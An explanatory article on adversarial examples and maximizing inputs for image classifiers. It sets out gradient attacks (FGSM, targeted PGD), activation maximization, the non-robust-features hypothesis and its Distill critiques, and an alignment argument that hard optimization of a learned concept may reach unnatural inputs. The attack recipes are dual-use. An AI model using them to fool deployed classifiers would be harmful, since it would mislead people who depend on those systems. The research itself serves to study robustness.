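# Non-robust predictive features and what unnatural maximizing inputs show about learned concepts

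## What are maximizing inputs, and what is disputed about them?

An image classifier takes in a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "school bus". A maximizing input is the input a search finds that gives a chosen output or neuron in the model the highest value. For the "cat" output, it is the image with the highest cat score the search could find. If the classifier had standard training, which only minimizes error on unmodified data, that image usually looks to people like colored static. Researchers disagree about what the static shows. The model's category may differ from the human one, cat photographs may contain a real regularity that people do not see, or the static may reflect little more than how the search works.

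Maximizing inputs are related to the better-known adversarial examples, which are ordinary inputs changed so slightly that they look the same to people, but the model's answer changes. Both are found using the gradient of a model's output with respect to its input.

### Pixels, scores and gradients

A classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers. A color image 224 pixels wide and 224 high becomes 150,528 numbers, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. A neural network classifier passes these numbers through a series of layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the numbers from the layer before and applies a simple nonlinear rule, such as replacing negative results with zero. The last layer outputs one number per class, called the class score.

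Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, worked with a typical network of that period. It sorted pictures from ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, into 1,000 classes after training on 1.2 million of them. If S_c is the score for class c, a final step called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

P_c = exp(S_c) / (sum of exp(S_k) over all classes k)

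A score can be any number, but a probability depends on how far one score is above the rest. The probability of "cat" can therefore rise because the score for "cat" goes up or because the other scores go down.

Training sets a model's weights by reducing a loss, for instance the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. The training program computes how the loss would change with a small change in each weight, then nudges all the weights in the direction that lowers it. *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, an essay on adversarial examples and AI alignment, points out that the property that makes this possible also makes it easy to hold the weights fixed and compute how the output score would change with a small change in each pixel. The result is one slope per pixel, positive where raising the pixel's value would raise the score and negative where lowering it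 would.

The simplest case is a linear model, where the score is a weighted sum of pixel values plus a constant. The slopes are the weights, and they are the same for every picture. A deep network is far from linear, but Simonyan and colleagues approximated it as linear near a given image, using the gradient at that image as the weights. One backward pass through the network computes all the slopes. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) still teaches the technique under the name of saliency maps, which highlight the pixels where a small change would most change the prediction.

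Many small slopes can together change a class's score a lot. As an invented example, suppose that the slopes in a 224-by-224 color image average 0.01 in size, on a scale where each value runs from 0 to 1. We then shift every value by 1/255, the smallest step an ordinary image file can record, in whichever direction raises the score. If the linear approximation holds, the score rises by 150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255, or about 5.9. Under the softmax, this increase multiplies the odds of the class against all the others by more than 350, provided the other scores don't change. Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy used this reasoning to build a real attack in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). They hypothesized that neural networks behave too much like linear models to resist it.

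### Stepping toward a wrong label inside a budget

Projected gradient descent is the usual way to make an adversarial example. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) argued that it is the strongest attack that uses only gradients, and *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes it as the standard benchmark. The version that aims at a particular wrong label works as follows.

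1. Take a real image x, say a panda, and a target class t, say "gibbon". Fix a perturbation budget ε, the largest allowed change to the input under a stated distance. Under the L∞ distance no single pixel value may move by more than ε. Under the L2 distance the limit applies to the square root of the summed squares of all the changes.
2. Start from a random point inside the budget around x.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss for the label "gibbon" with respect to the pixels, and move every pixel value by a small fixed amount α in the direction that lowers this loss.
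4. Project back into the budget. With L∞ this means clipping: any value that has strayed more than ε from the original returns to the nearest allowed value.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for a set number of rounds.

In symbols, with Π for the projection and L for the loss, each round computes

x_new = Π( x_old − α · sign(∇L(x_old, t)) )

Mądry and colleagues wrote the untargeted version, which has a plus sign and uses the true label instead of t. It increases the loss on the true label without aiming for a particular wrong label. The targeted version follows from the problem in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) of minimizing the loss on the target label without changing any pixel by more than ε.

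The fast gradient sign method, an older attack by Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy that needs less computation, takes a single step of full size ε. An imperceptible change made this way switched the label that GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, gave an image from "panda" to "gibbon". In another of their tests, a network misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers.

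Mądry and colleagues measured how attacks affected a small network that read handwritten digits. It labeled 99.2% of clean test images correctly, but only 6.4% after the one-step attack changed each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is a large change for such simple images. As they note, an attacker who can change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image into the same uniform gray, and we can learn nothing about the model from an error on a gray square. For small color photographs, they allowed each pixel value to change by up to 8 on the usual scale of 0 to 255, in steps of 2.

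Gradient searches from 100,000 random starting points around the same image ended about as far apart as random points in the allowed region, yet reached almost equal losses. A photograph therefore has a great many damaging perturbations around it, and a gradient search can find one from nearly any starting point.

### Climbing a score from noise

Activation maximization drops both the photograph and the budget. Dumitru Erhan, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues introduced it in 2009 as a way to see what a neuron responds to. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, give the basic recipe. Freeze the weights. Choose a neuron or a class score, and call its value a(x). Begin with an image of random noise, compute the gradient of a with respect to the pixels, and take a step uphill:

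x_new = x_old + η · ∂a/∂x

Here η is the step size. The procedure recomputes the gradient at the new image and takes another step, repeating until the value passes a chosen threshold or it reaches the step limit. No projection constrains the image, and the procedure's only information about what a cat looks like comes from the network's weights.

A search for the "most cat-like" image can maximize either the model's raw score for "cat" or the probability that the softmax computes from the scores of all classes. Simonyan and colleagues maximized the raw score, because the probability can also be raised by lowering the other classes' scores, and their attempts with the probability gave visually weaker results. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article in the online journal Distill, reports the same preference but leaves open whether the softmax is simply harder to optimize through. However,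 Nguyen and colleagues observe that an image made to maximize the raw score for "hartebeest", an African antelope, is likely to raise the score for "impala" as well, and that another class can even end up with the highest score. The image with the highest cat score is therefore not necessarily the one that the model most clearly separates from other classes.

On a model with standard training, either choice tends to produce an image that looks like noise. Nguyen and colleagues show an image made by maximizing the "bell pepper" output of CaffeNet, a well-known ImageNet network. The network labels the image a bell pepper, but a person sees only fine-grained noise. *Feature Visualization* adds that carefully tuning the step size does not solve the problem. A long enough search brings out some of what the neuron detects in real pictures, but high-frequency patterns still dominate the image. Producing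 a recognizable picture generally requires an image prior, a constraint or penalty that steers the search toward images with the statistics of natural ones.

Activation maximization and the search for adversarial examples are closely related. Nguyen and colleagues explain that if activation maximization starts from a real photograph instead of noise, it easily produces an adversarial example, such as a barely altered photo of a school bus that a network labels "ostrich". These demonstrations date from 2013 to 2019 and used convolutional networks from those years, so the results may not hold for every later kind of model.

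### The most cat-like cat

The noise became part of an argument about human values in 2019, when Katja Grace, a researcher on the future of AI, published a post called "But exactly how complex and fragile?". She was responding to Eliezer Yudkowsky's claim, made ten years earlier, that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless it is shaped by goals inherited in detail from human morality. This is often taken to mean that even a slightly wrong description of the good leads to disaster. Grace doubted it. She argued that people who write a description by hand may leave out something essential, but that machine learning makes different kinds of errors. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* repeats her example of a programmer who might forget the nostrils when specifying a face, whereas image generators trained on photographs include them.

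Adversarial examples seem like an obvious objection, since the learned category and the human one disagree completely on them. In a comment under the post, Daniel Kokotajlo, who works on AI forecasting, asked whether they are the right kind of case. He drew on Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking what it stood for once someone optimizes for it. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* distinguishes several ways this happens. In the adversarial variant, an agent with different goals causes the breakdown. In the extremal variant, selecting for the measure leads to conditions where the old relationship no longer holds, even if nobody intends harm. For example, a taste for sugar served people well when sweet food was scarce but serves them badly now that sweet food is everywhere.

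Kokotajlo placed adversarial examples under the adversarial variant. An AI that reshapes the world to suit an imperfect idea of the good would fall under the extremal one. On that view, adversarial examples prove that large gaps exist between human and learned categories, but perhaps only a hostile search has a real chance of hitting one. If so, an AI that sincerely pursues what it has learned would mostly miss the gaps, and they would pose little danger.

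He called this an optimistic conjecture and proposed testing it by finding the image that maximally triggers a classifier and looking at it. If the image the model rates as most cat-like looks like a cat to people, then by analogy the best possible world according to a learned idea of the good should be fairly good too. If the image looks like nothing recognizable, the analogy suggests that world may not be good. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes the same danger. A function that evaluates actions correctly on almost all natural inputs may still be unsafe for guiding an enormous search through unnatural ones. Kokotajlo then quoted the passage of *Feature Visualization* about noise and nonsensical patterns, and wondered whether it already showed that the answer to his question was no. He added that he did not know enough about machine learning to be sure.

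Activation maximization suits the test because it starts from noise and optimizes only for a high score, so any disagreement between model and person is a by-product. An attack with a budget is designed to produce that disagreement, since the budget keeps the picture looking like a panda while the search changes the label. However, activation maximization adjusts each pixel with the same gradients that an attacker would use, and *Feature Visualization* describes the resulting patterns as closely related to adversarial examples. It is therefore open to dispute whether these patterns are a fair sample of what ordinary optimization finds at its extreme.

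### What the noise might mean

On the *wrong-concept reading*, the maximizing input shows that the model's category covers different things from the human category it was meant to match. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* raises this worry about bird classifiers, which may have learned "a squiggly alien set in imagespace" that includes obvious non-birds and excludes obvious birds. It would support this reading if the pattern that fills the maximizing input also led the model to label real pictures of non-cats as cats.

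According to the *alien-concept reading*, the maximizing input shows a pattern that predicts the label but that people do not perceive or use. In a 2019 paper about adversarial examples, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues popularized the claim that such patterns exist. The reading would gain support if the pattern, separated from everything people recognize, still picked out the right label on photographs not used in training.

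According to the *artifact reading*, a maximizing input looks the way it does because of the search, or because of model behavior that no data constrained, and it is weak evidence of what the model uses on ordinary inputs. *Feature Visualization* tends toward this reading when it describes such images as "kind of cheating", because they activate neurons in ways that do not occur in real life. The reading would gain support if changing the search removed the pattern but left the model's answers on ordinary photographs unchanged.

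A single image may contain some of each, and the wrong-concept and alien-concept readings can be hard to tell apart. A pattern could track the label across every photograph of a cat ever taken and still give a top score to static, since no photograph tests how it responds to static.

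## How can a feature predict the label and yet be easy to flip?

The alien-concept reading can be right only if a pattern can predict the label on new photographs and yet be reversed by a change too small for people to notice. A pattern predicts the label well when its difference between classes is large relative to its variation within each class. It is easy to flip when that same difference is small relative to the perturbation budget. A faint but very consistent pattern can therefore predict the label very well and still be easy to flip.

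Suppose images come from two equally common classes, y = +1 and y = −1, and a classifier measures two independent, normally distributed numbers in each image. The coarse feature x₁, perhaps the overall shape of an animal, has mean y and standard deviation 1. The fine feature x₂, perhaps a faint texture, has mean 0.1y and standard deviation 0.05. The class means are ten times closer together in the fine feature, but its standard deviation is twenty times smaller, so it predicts the class better. Guessing the class from the sign of the coarse feature alone gives 84.1% accuracy, compared with 97.7% for the fine feature alone and 98.7% for the best combination of the two.

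If an attacker shifts each number by up to 0.2, the average coarse value in class +1 falls from 1 to 0.8, and the coarse feature's accuracy falls only to 78.8%. The average fine value falls from 0.1 to −0.1, which is typical of the other class, and the fine feature's accuracy falls to 2.3%.

The best classifier weights each feature by its mean divided by its variance, which is 1 for the coarse feature and 0.1/0.0025 = 40 for the fine one. The log-odds in favor of class +1 are 2(x₁ + 40x₂). A typical input from that class, with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.1, has log-odds of +10, or about 22,000 to 1 in favor of the right answer. Lowering only the fine feature by 0.2 takes the log-odds to −6, or about 400 to 1 in favor of the wrong one. A person who perceives only the coarse feature would see no change in the image.

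### Usefulness with and without an attacker

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, gave these ideas exact definitions. They define a feature f as any function from an input to a number, scaled so that it has mean zero and variance one over the data. The scaling stops a feature from seeming more useful just because its numbers are bigger. For a problem with two classes, y = ±1, a feature is *ρ-useful*, for some ρ above zero, if

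E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ

Here E is the average over the data distribution. When the classes are equally common, this average is the ordinary correlation between the feature and the label, so it cannot exceed 1. If a feature f correlates negatively with the label, −f is useful instead.

A useful feature is *γ-robustly useful*, for some γ above zero, if

E[ inf over δ in Δ(x) of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ

Δ(x) is the set of allowed changes to the input x, such as all those within a budget ε. The "inf" means the worst case over this set, which the attacker picks separately for each input. A *useful non-robust feature* is ρ-useful for some ρ clearly above zero but is not γ-robustly useful for any γ ≥ 0, which means the worst allowed changes push its average agreement with the label below zero.

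To apply these definitions to the example, we divide each feature by its standard deviation over both classes together, which is about 1.41 for the coarse feature and 0.112 for the fine one. The coarse feature has a usefulness of 0.71 and the fine one 0.89. A worst-case shift of 0.2 in each feature changes these to 0.57 and −0.89, so the coarse feature is robust, and the fine one is useful but non-robust.

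### What each loss rewards

In this framework, a classifier adds up its features with weights w_f and a constant b, then answers with the sign of the total. In a deep network, the features are the numbers in the next-to-last layer, and the last layer does the adding. The simplest loss for standard training that Ilyas and colleagues consider is

−E[ y · (b + Σ w_f · f(x)) ]

When the classes are equally common, the constant b contributes nothing to the average loss, which is then minus the sum of each feature's weight times its usefulness. For the two scaled features, it is −(0.71w₁ + 0.89w₂), so a unit of weight on the fine feature lowers the loss more than a unit on the coarse one. The formula doesn't include robustness, so training this way does not favor an animal's shape over an equally predictive texture that nobody can see.

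Robust training minimizes the loss on the worst perturbed version of each input:

E[ max over δ in Δ(x) of L(x + δ, y) ]

With positive weights, the loss in the example becomes −(0.57w₁ − 0.89w₂), so any positive weight on the fine feature now raises the loss. A negative weight would raise it too, because the attacker would then shift the feature the other way. Robust training therefore drops the fine feature. This lowers accuracy on clean inputs from 98.7% to 84.1%, but accuracy under attack is 78.8%, compared with 7.6% for the classifier that uses both features.

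### Many weak hints

In an image, a feature as precise as the fine feature could be the average of thousands of measurements that are each almost useless for predicting the label. This framework is loosely based on an earlier model from *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018). That model has one robust feature, which equals the label y with a probability of, say, 95% and −y otherwise. It also has a large number d of weak features, each with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

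With 10,000 weak features and η = 0.03, for instance, each feature alone gives the right label about 51% of the time, but their average gives it 99.9% of the time. Shifting each feature by 0.06 makes them all look as though they came from the other class. The same shift barely affects the robust feature, whose value is always +1 or −1.

Tsipras and colleagues proved that this applies to every classifier. If the robust feature is right 95% of the time, a classifier with at least 99% accuracy on clean data has at most 19% accuracy under attack. When an attack reverses all the weak features of an input whose robust feature is correct, the result looks just like a clean input from the other class whose robust feature is wrong. A classifier that gets those rare clean inputs right must therefore get the attacked ones wrong. More training data would not help, because the conflict is in the distribution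 itself.

Accuracy and robustness do not always conflict, though. Ilyas and colleagues also describe a two-dimensional problem in which some classifier is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. Standard training still produces a fragile classifier because it puts weight on a predictive non-robust feature that the task does not require. Robust training ignores that feature and loses no accuracy.

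### Two ways to measure distance

Whether a feature counts as robust depends on how we measure the size of a change. Suppose we record the fine feature in units twenty times smaller, so that its mean is 2y and its standard deviation is 1. It still gives 97.7% accuracy, and its relation to the label is the same, but it now counts as robust because a shift of 0.2 in the new units only lowers its usefulness from 0.89 to 0.80.

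The paper's theoretical model expresses this observation geometrically. The inputs of each class form a bell-shaped cloud in a high-dimensional space, and the two clouds have the same shape and lie on opposite sides of the origin. A learner estimates their centers and shape, then assigns each new input to the class under which it is more likely. The shape defines a natural measure of distance for the data, the Mahalanobis distance, in which a step counts as long if the cloud is narrow in that direction. The limit on the attacker's changes uses L2 distance instead, which treats all directions alike.

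Where the cloud is narrow, a step that is short in L2 can be long relative to the spread of the data and carry an input into the region typical of the other class. Ilyas and colleagues attribute adversarial vulnerability in this model to the mismatch between these two distances. They prove that, for a fixed total amount of variation, an attacker does the least damage when the clouds are spherical, because the two distances then agree up to a constant factor. They describe adversarial examples as a human phenomenon because people chose the distance that makes some of the data's predictive patterns fragile.

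Robust training in this model still learns the correct centers, but the shape it learns is a blend of the true shape and a sphere, and it becomes rounder as the budget grows. This treats the narrow directions as noisier than they are. The proof covers small budgets and uses a slightly relaxed version of the problem. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) solves a closely related problem exactly and shows that the best classifier under an L2 attack adds the same constant to the variance in every direction.

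In the two-feature example, an L2 budget of 0.2 makes that constant about 0.21. The weights on the raw features fall from 1 and 40 to about 0.83 and 0.47. Accuracy on clean inputs falls from 98.7% to 85.5%, while accuracy under attack rises from 9.0% to 79.6%. The angle between the direction in which the score rises fastest and the line joining the two class centers is 83 degrees under standard training and 24 degrees under robust training. Ilyas and colleagues prove a worst-case version of this result, which is also relevant to what a maximizing input looks like.

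### A robust feature mixed with noise

In August 2019, the journal Distill published six comments on the paper, two of which challenged the definition itself. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, looked at linear features, which are weighted sums of the input's values with weights a. For these, the usefulness that remains under attack has a simple form:

E[ y · f(x) ] − ε · ‖a‖* / ‖a‖_Σ

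The first term is the ordinary usefulness. In the second term, ‖a‖_Σ is the standard deviation of the weighted sum over the data, and ‖a‖* is the most an attacker with a budget of 1 could move that sum. If the budget limits each value separately, ‖a‖* is the sum of the absolute weights. For the fine feature in the example, the expression gives 0.89 − 0.2/0.112, or −0.89, as before.

Goh applied the formula to pictures of trucks and frogs from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small color photographs. He split the data into its main directions of variation and plotted the usefulness of each against its robustness. The fine-grained directions were less useful and less robust, and no single direction stood out as useful but non-robust. But he could make such features by combining directions. Adding up many weak, fragile directions gave a feature like the pooled hints of Tsipras and colleagues.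 He considered this kind closest to the paper's idea of a non-robust feature.

His other construction exposes a flaw in the definition of a useful non-robust feature. He mixed a useful robust feature with a useless non-robust one, and the result also met the definition. We can reproduce this by adding a third number x₃ to the example, pure noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.05 in both classes. The mixture x₁ + 10x₃ has a usefulness of 0.67, nearly as high as the coarse feature's, but a worst-case shift of 0.2 in each number lowers it to −0.80. The mixture therefore meets the definition without containing any alien pattern, since all its information about the label comes from the coarse feature and its fragility comes from the noise.

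In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) agreed that their framework allows such mixtures but argued that their experiments rule them out as an explanation. In one experiment, they perturbed images toward a wrong class and trained new models on them with that class as the label. An attack on a mixed feature would flip only the noise, and the predictive part would still indicate the original class. A new model would then learn to connect that part with the wrong label and fail on ordinary photographs, but the models they trained did not fail. If that reply is right, the case for alien patterns depends on the experiments, since the definition cannot distinguish a faint signal from a contaminated strong one. Goh called finding a definition that could do so an open problem.

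### Does every distribution have non-robust features?

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, called this definition of non-robust features vacuous. He argued that every data distribution has such features, so we learn nothing about a distribution's structure by finding them. Each robust feature also has a non-robust counterpart that agrees with it on the data.

A twin is easy to construct when the data leave part of the input space empty. Suppose one pixel, x₄, is black in every image, with value 0. Then x₁ + 10x₄ equals the coarse feature on every image that occurs, so its usefulness is also 0.71. An attacker who can shift each number by 0.2 can change the black pixel too, which lowers the usefulness to −0.85. Unlike in Goh's mixture, only the coarse feature varies in the data, and the fragility comes entirely from how the function behaves on images that never occur.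 Even if the data fill the whole space, we can change a function at scattered points that have zero probability but lie arbitrarily close to every input. Its usefulness stays the same, but an attacker can always reach one of the altered points.

Models can end up with such functions in practice. *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (2018) studied a linear classifier on data that vary in only k of d dimensions and are always zero in the others. The weights on the zero dimensions affect neither accuracy on the data nor the standard loss, so training on that loss doesn't correct them. The paper proves that gradient descent can produce a classifier with the best possible accuracy but a high error rate under attack. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) makes the general point that even an optimal classifier can have adversarial examples when the data do not fill the input space.

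This objection affects how we should read a maximizing input, because the definition gives two different things the same name. The fine texture in the two-feature example is a real regularity in the images, as the alien-concept reading requires, while the twin's fragile part is model behavior that no data constrained, as the artifact reading says.

In their published response to Nakkiran, the authors addressed his experiments but did not directly answer the charge of vacuity. They came closest in a general clarification in the same discussion, where they wrote that the existence of well-generalizing non-robust functions in the data does not mean that any given model will learn them, and that some may be learnable only by certain architectures. This is a partial concession. If such functions always exist, the informative question is which ones training finds, and only evidence about trained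 models can answer it.

### Narrower definitions

One way to meet Nakkiran's objection is to consider only the features that a particular kind of model would use. *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?* (Tsilivis and Kempe, 2022) does this for an idealized neural network that is infinitely wide and trained in tiny steps. Such a network behaves like a kernel method, which bases its predictions on a fixed measure of similarity to the training images. Breaking that measure down into its independent components gives a definite list of features.

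Tsilivis and Kempe also judged features by accuracy instead of correlation. A useful feature must beat always guessing the more common label, and it counts as non-robust if an attack can drive its accuracy to zero or near zero. Some components were both useful and non-robust, and they could be displayed as images. The robust features were mostly the components with the largest weight in the kernel, which such networks learn first. These results are direct evidence that useful non-robust features exist in a restricted, non-arbitrary set. However, they come from idealized networks, and the kernels of ordinary networks can change substantially during training.

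Measuring accuracy also avoids a weakness of averages. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (2022) gives the example of a feature whose class means lie 2.1ε apart. An attacker can move each class by ε toward the other, leaving a gap of 0.1ε. The feature still counts as robust under a test based on means, although the attack makes the two classes almost impossible to tell apart.

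Other papers define "useful" or "feature" more narrowly. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) calls a feature "truly useful" only if it works across several ways of training a model, not just learning from labeled examples. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) restricts "feature" to properties of the data and calls adversarial examples that do not directly exploit these features "adversarial bugs".

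The 2019 definitions are still in use. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) applies them to medical images with several classes. It calls a feature non-robust if a small perturbation makes it correlate with a different class. In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026), the researchers instead built artificial data in which they knew every feature's type in advance. They gave robust features a strong signal and made non-robust ones weak but more numerous, which they describe as an approximation.

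## Can a model learn from adversarial patterns alone?

If a pattern that people cannot see predicts the label, a model should be able to learn from it even when everything visible in the picture is useless or misleading. Ilyas and colleagues tested this by rebuilding the training sets of two image collections, training ordinary classifiers on them, and measuring how well those classifiers labeled real photographs. In one of the rebuilt sets, every picture looks mislabeled to a person. A classifier trained on it still correctly labeled 43.7% of the CIFAR-10 test photographs, compared with 10% for guessing among the ten equally common classes.

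The critics who commented in Distill offered other explanations for this number but did not dispute it. They suggested that the information might come from faint traces of visible features or from the model used to make the pictures.

### Copying a robust model's representation

Nobody has a list of the robust features in a photograph, so a program cannot delete the rest. To build their *robust dataset*, Ilyas and colleagues used the numbers in the next-to-last layer of a robustly trained model as a stand-in for the robust features.

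1. Take a training image x with label y, and compute g(x), the numbers in the robust model's next-to-last layer.
2. Pick a second training image x₀ at random, regardless of its label.
3. Starting from x₀, adjust the pixels by gradient descent to find an image x_r that minimizes ‖g(x_r) − g(x)‖₂, the distance between the two representations. For CIFAR-10 this took 1,000 steps.
4. Store x_r with the label y.

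Features that the robust model ignores should stay roughly as they were in x₀, and they have no correlation with y because x₀ was chosen at random. Repeating the steps with a standard model gives a *non-robust dataset* for comparison. Its pictures mostly still look like x₀, so one that a person would call a ship may have the label "dog".

The table shows how classifiers trained on each dataset performed on the original CIFAR-10 test photographs, with and without an L2-bounded attack.

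| Training | Clean photographs | Attack, budget 0.25 | Attack, budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training, original photographs | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Robust training, original photographs | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Standard training, robust dataset | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Standard training, non-robust dataset | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Standard training on the robust dataset produced a partly robust classifier. Engstrom and colleagues therefore call the dataset a counterexample to any claim that a usual part of training, such as the architecture or the optimizer, makes models fragile regardless of the data.

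But much of the robustness did not carry over. Under the weaker attack, the new classifier scored 77.33% on the robust dataset's own training images, 62.49% on fresh images made the same way, and about 48% on ordinary test photographs. The dataset also contains some of the results of robust training, because gradient descent adds to each picture whatever the robust model responds to. The experiment therefore does not show that photographs would be enough for robustness if we could strip out their non-robust features.

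*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* repeated the test with AutoAttack, a more reliable combination of several attacks. A classifier trained on a robust dataset kept 18.93% accuracy at an L2 budget of 0.5, a little less than in the original experiment, and about 12% at an L∞ budget of 4/255. Ordinary training choices had a large effect. Accuracy under the L2 attack was 19.49% with the usual random flips and crops of the training images, but 8.24% without them. The original finding therefore holds in a weaker form. Changing the data alone gives some robustness, but far less than robust training does.

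### Cats labeled as deer

The non-robust dataset suggests that patterns people cannot see are enough to train a classifier. A more direct test uses ordinary adversarial examples. Ilyas and colleagues altered each CIFAR-10 training image by running projected gradient descent toward a target class t on a model with standard training, for 100 steps within an L2 budget of 0.5. A change of that size, spread evenly over the 3,072 numbers in an image, moves each number by about 2 on the usual scale of 0 to 255. They then stored the altered image with the label t.

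They chose the target class t in two ways. In the *random-label dataset*, t is a random class for each image. In the *permuted-label dataset*, t is always the next class in the list, so every cat is labeled "deer" and every deer is labeled "dog". They then trained a new classifier on one of these datasets in the standard way and tested it on unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

Training with random labels gave 63.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and training with permuted labels gave 43.7%, compared with 95.3% for the original training set. On CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set with somewhat different photographs, the scores were 55% and 44%, so the result is unlikely to come from overuse of the original test set.

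The same experiments on Restricted ImageNet, which groups 203 ImageNet classes into nine broad ones such as "dog", "bird" and "insect", gave 87.9% accuracy with the random labels and 64.4% with the permuted labels, compared with 96.6% for the original data. Uniform guessing would give 11%. These results are harder to interpret than those on CIFAR-10 because 118 of the 203 classes are dogs, so always answering "dog" would give 58% if each class has equally many test images.

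As a control, they remade both datasets using a robust model instead of the standard one. Small perturbations rarely change a robust model's output, so they should add little that predicts the target class. Accuracy fell to 25.2% for the classifier trained on random labels and 5.8% for the one trained on permuted labels. The second classifier had instead learned from what the pictures showed. It gave test photographs the permuted label 65.5% of the time, for example labeling cats "deer", as in its training set.

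The classifier trained on the permuted-label dataset from the standard model gave the true label 43.7% of the time and the label paired with the visible animal in training only 16.2% of the time. It could have learned the first association from the perturbation and the second from the visible animal, and it relied more on the perturbation.

### What a useless pattern would have taught

A perturbation could change a model's answer without containing any information about real images. For example, the model might be sensitive to something that happened to match the labels in its training set but has no relation to them in new photographs. If the perturbations worked this way, the mislabeled datasets would have produced poor classifiers, for the reason shown in the previous section's two-feature example. Engstrom and colleagues made the same argument against Goh's mixed features.

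With only two classes, permuting the labels means swapping them. An attack with a limit of 0.2 moves an input from class +1 toward class −1, and we store it with the label −1. The coarse feature still points to class +1, with an average of 0.8, while the fine feature now looks typical of class −1. A learner that fits this dataset as well as possible gives the coarse feature a weight of −0.8 and the fine feature a weight of 40. Although its weight on the coarse feature has the wrong sign, it labels 93.1% of clean inputs correctly.

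Suppose the fine feature is instead pure noise with the same spread, and the attacked model is sensitive to it by mistake. The attack shifts the noise by 0.2, so the noise predicts the new labels almost perfectly in the altered dataset, and the learner gives it a weight of 80. The noise doesn't predict the labels of clean inputs, so the coarse feature, whose weight still has the wrong sign, pulls the learner's accuracy on them down to 42%, slightly worse than chance. The always-black pixel from the previous section fails the same way because it contains no information about clean images.

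A score of 43.7% with ten classes therefore shows that at least some of what the attack changed was useful for labeling real photographs. It does not show that every part of every perturbation is useful. Engstrom and colleagues acknowledge that faults in a model, and not only the data, can cause adversarial examples.

### Faint traces of visible features

The result on the random-label dataset has another possible explanation. A small perturbation cannot turn a cat's shape into a deer's, but it may make the shape very slightly more deer-like. If the labels are otherwise unrelated to the visible content, even this slight resemblance helps predict the label. Goh (2019) called this possibility "robust feature leakage" in a paper of the same name and measured how much of the result it could explain.

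In the two-feature example, even a weak leak can lead to high accuracy. Suppose a coin toss decides each new label, and the attack moves the coarse feature by 0.2 toward that label. The sign of the coarse feature then agrees with the new label in only 55% of the training examples. That is enough for a learner to find which sign goes with which class, and classifying by that sign alone gives 84.1% accuracy on clean inputs.

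To measure leakage in CIFAR-10, Goh used the ten features of a robust linear model, each a weighted sum of the pixel values. He proved that they were robust within an L2 distance of 0.25, half the budget Ilyas and colleagues used to make the datasets. A linear classifier trained using only these features on the random-label dataset correctly labeled 23.5% of the real test photographs. This is a lower limit on the leakage, since robust features from a deep network might leak more. Goh compared the 23.5% with a total of 88%, which is the Restricted ImageNet score. The CIFAR-10 total is 63.3%, so leakage may account for a larger share than his comparison suggests.

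In the permuted-label dataset, visible features are paired with the wrong labels. For example, almost every picture labeled "deer" shows a cat, and a small attack cannot change that. A learner that relies on shape and color will therefore learn to call cats deer and lose accuracy on real photographs. Goh's linear classifier scored 6.81% on this dataset, below the 10% expected from guessing. In the two-feature example, a learner that used only the coarse feature would score 15.9%.

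The model therefore reached 43.7% even though the visible evidence pointed the other way. Goh concluded that non-robust features plausibly account for most of that score, and Engstrom and colleagues replied that his concern had been one of their main reasons for making the permuted-label dataset. The leakage objection weakens only the higher of the two scores. It could also apply to the non-robust dataset, because the visible content there comes from random pictures and so does not contradict the labels.

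### A copy of the first model?

Every mislabeled picture was made using a model trained on correct labels, so the new classifier may merely recover what the first model learned. Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, argued that training the classifier this way is an indirect form of distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs.

He showed that a classifier could learn from wrong labels without any perturbations. He trained a network on CIFAR-10 for only two passes through the data, and it reached 63.1% accuracy on the test set. He then had it label all 50,000 training images and kept the 18,768 it got wrong, along with its incorrect labels. A new network trained only on these unaltered, mislabeled images reached 49.7% accuracy on the real test set, more than the permuted-label dataset had produced.

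A network can even learn to read digits from pictures of other objects. Wallace trained a network to read handwritten digits with 99.1% accuracy, then used it to label photographs of clothing from Fashion-MNIST. It might label a dress "8", for example. A second network trained only on these labeled photographs read 91.04% of real handwritten digits correctly. In this case, the information about digits can only have come from the first network, because the photographs contain no digits.

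Engstrom and colleagues answered that the new model could not be copying the first model's weights, since their experiments also worked when the two models had different architectures. It must be learning the patterns that the first model uses, which is their own hypothesis. If those patterns were useless on real photographs, a model that learned them would be useless too. They suggested that Wallace's first model might have linked green backgrounds with frogs and called a horse on grass a frog. The new model could learn the same link from that mistake, and the link would help on real photographs because frogs often appear against green.

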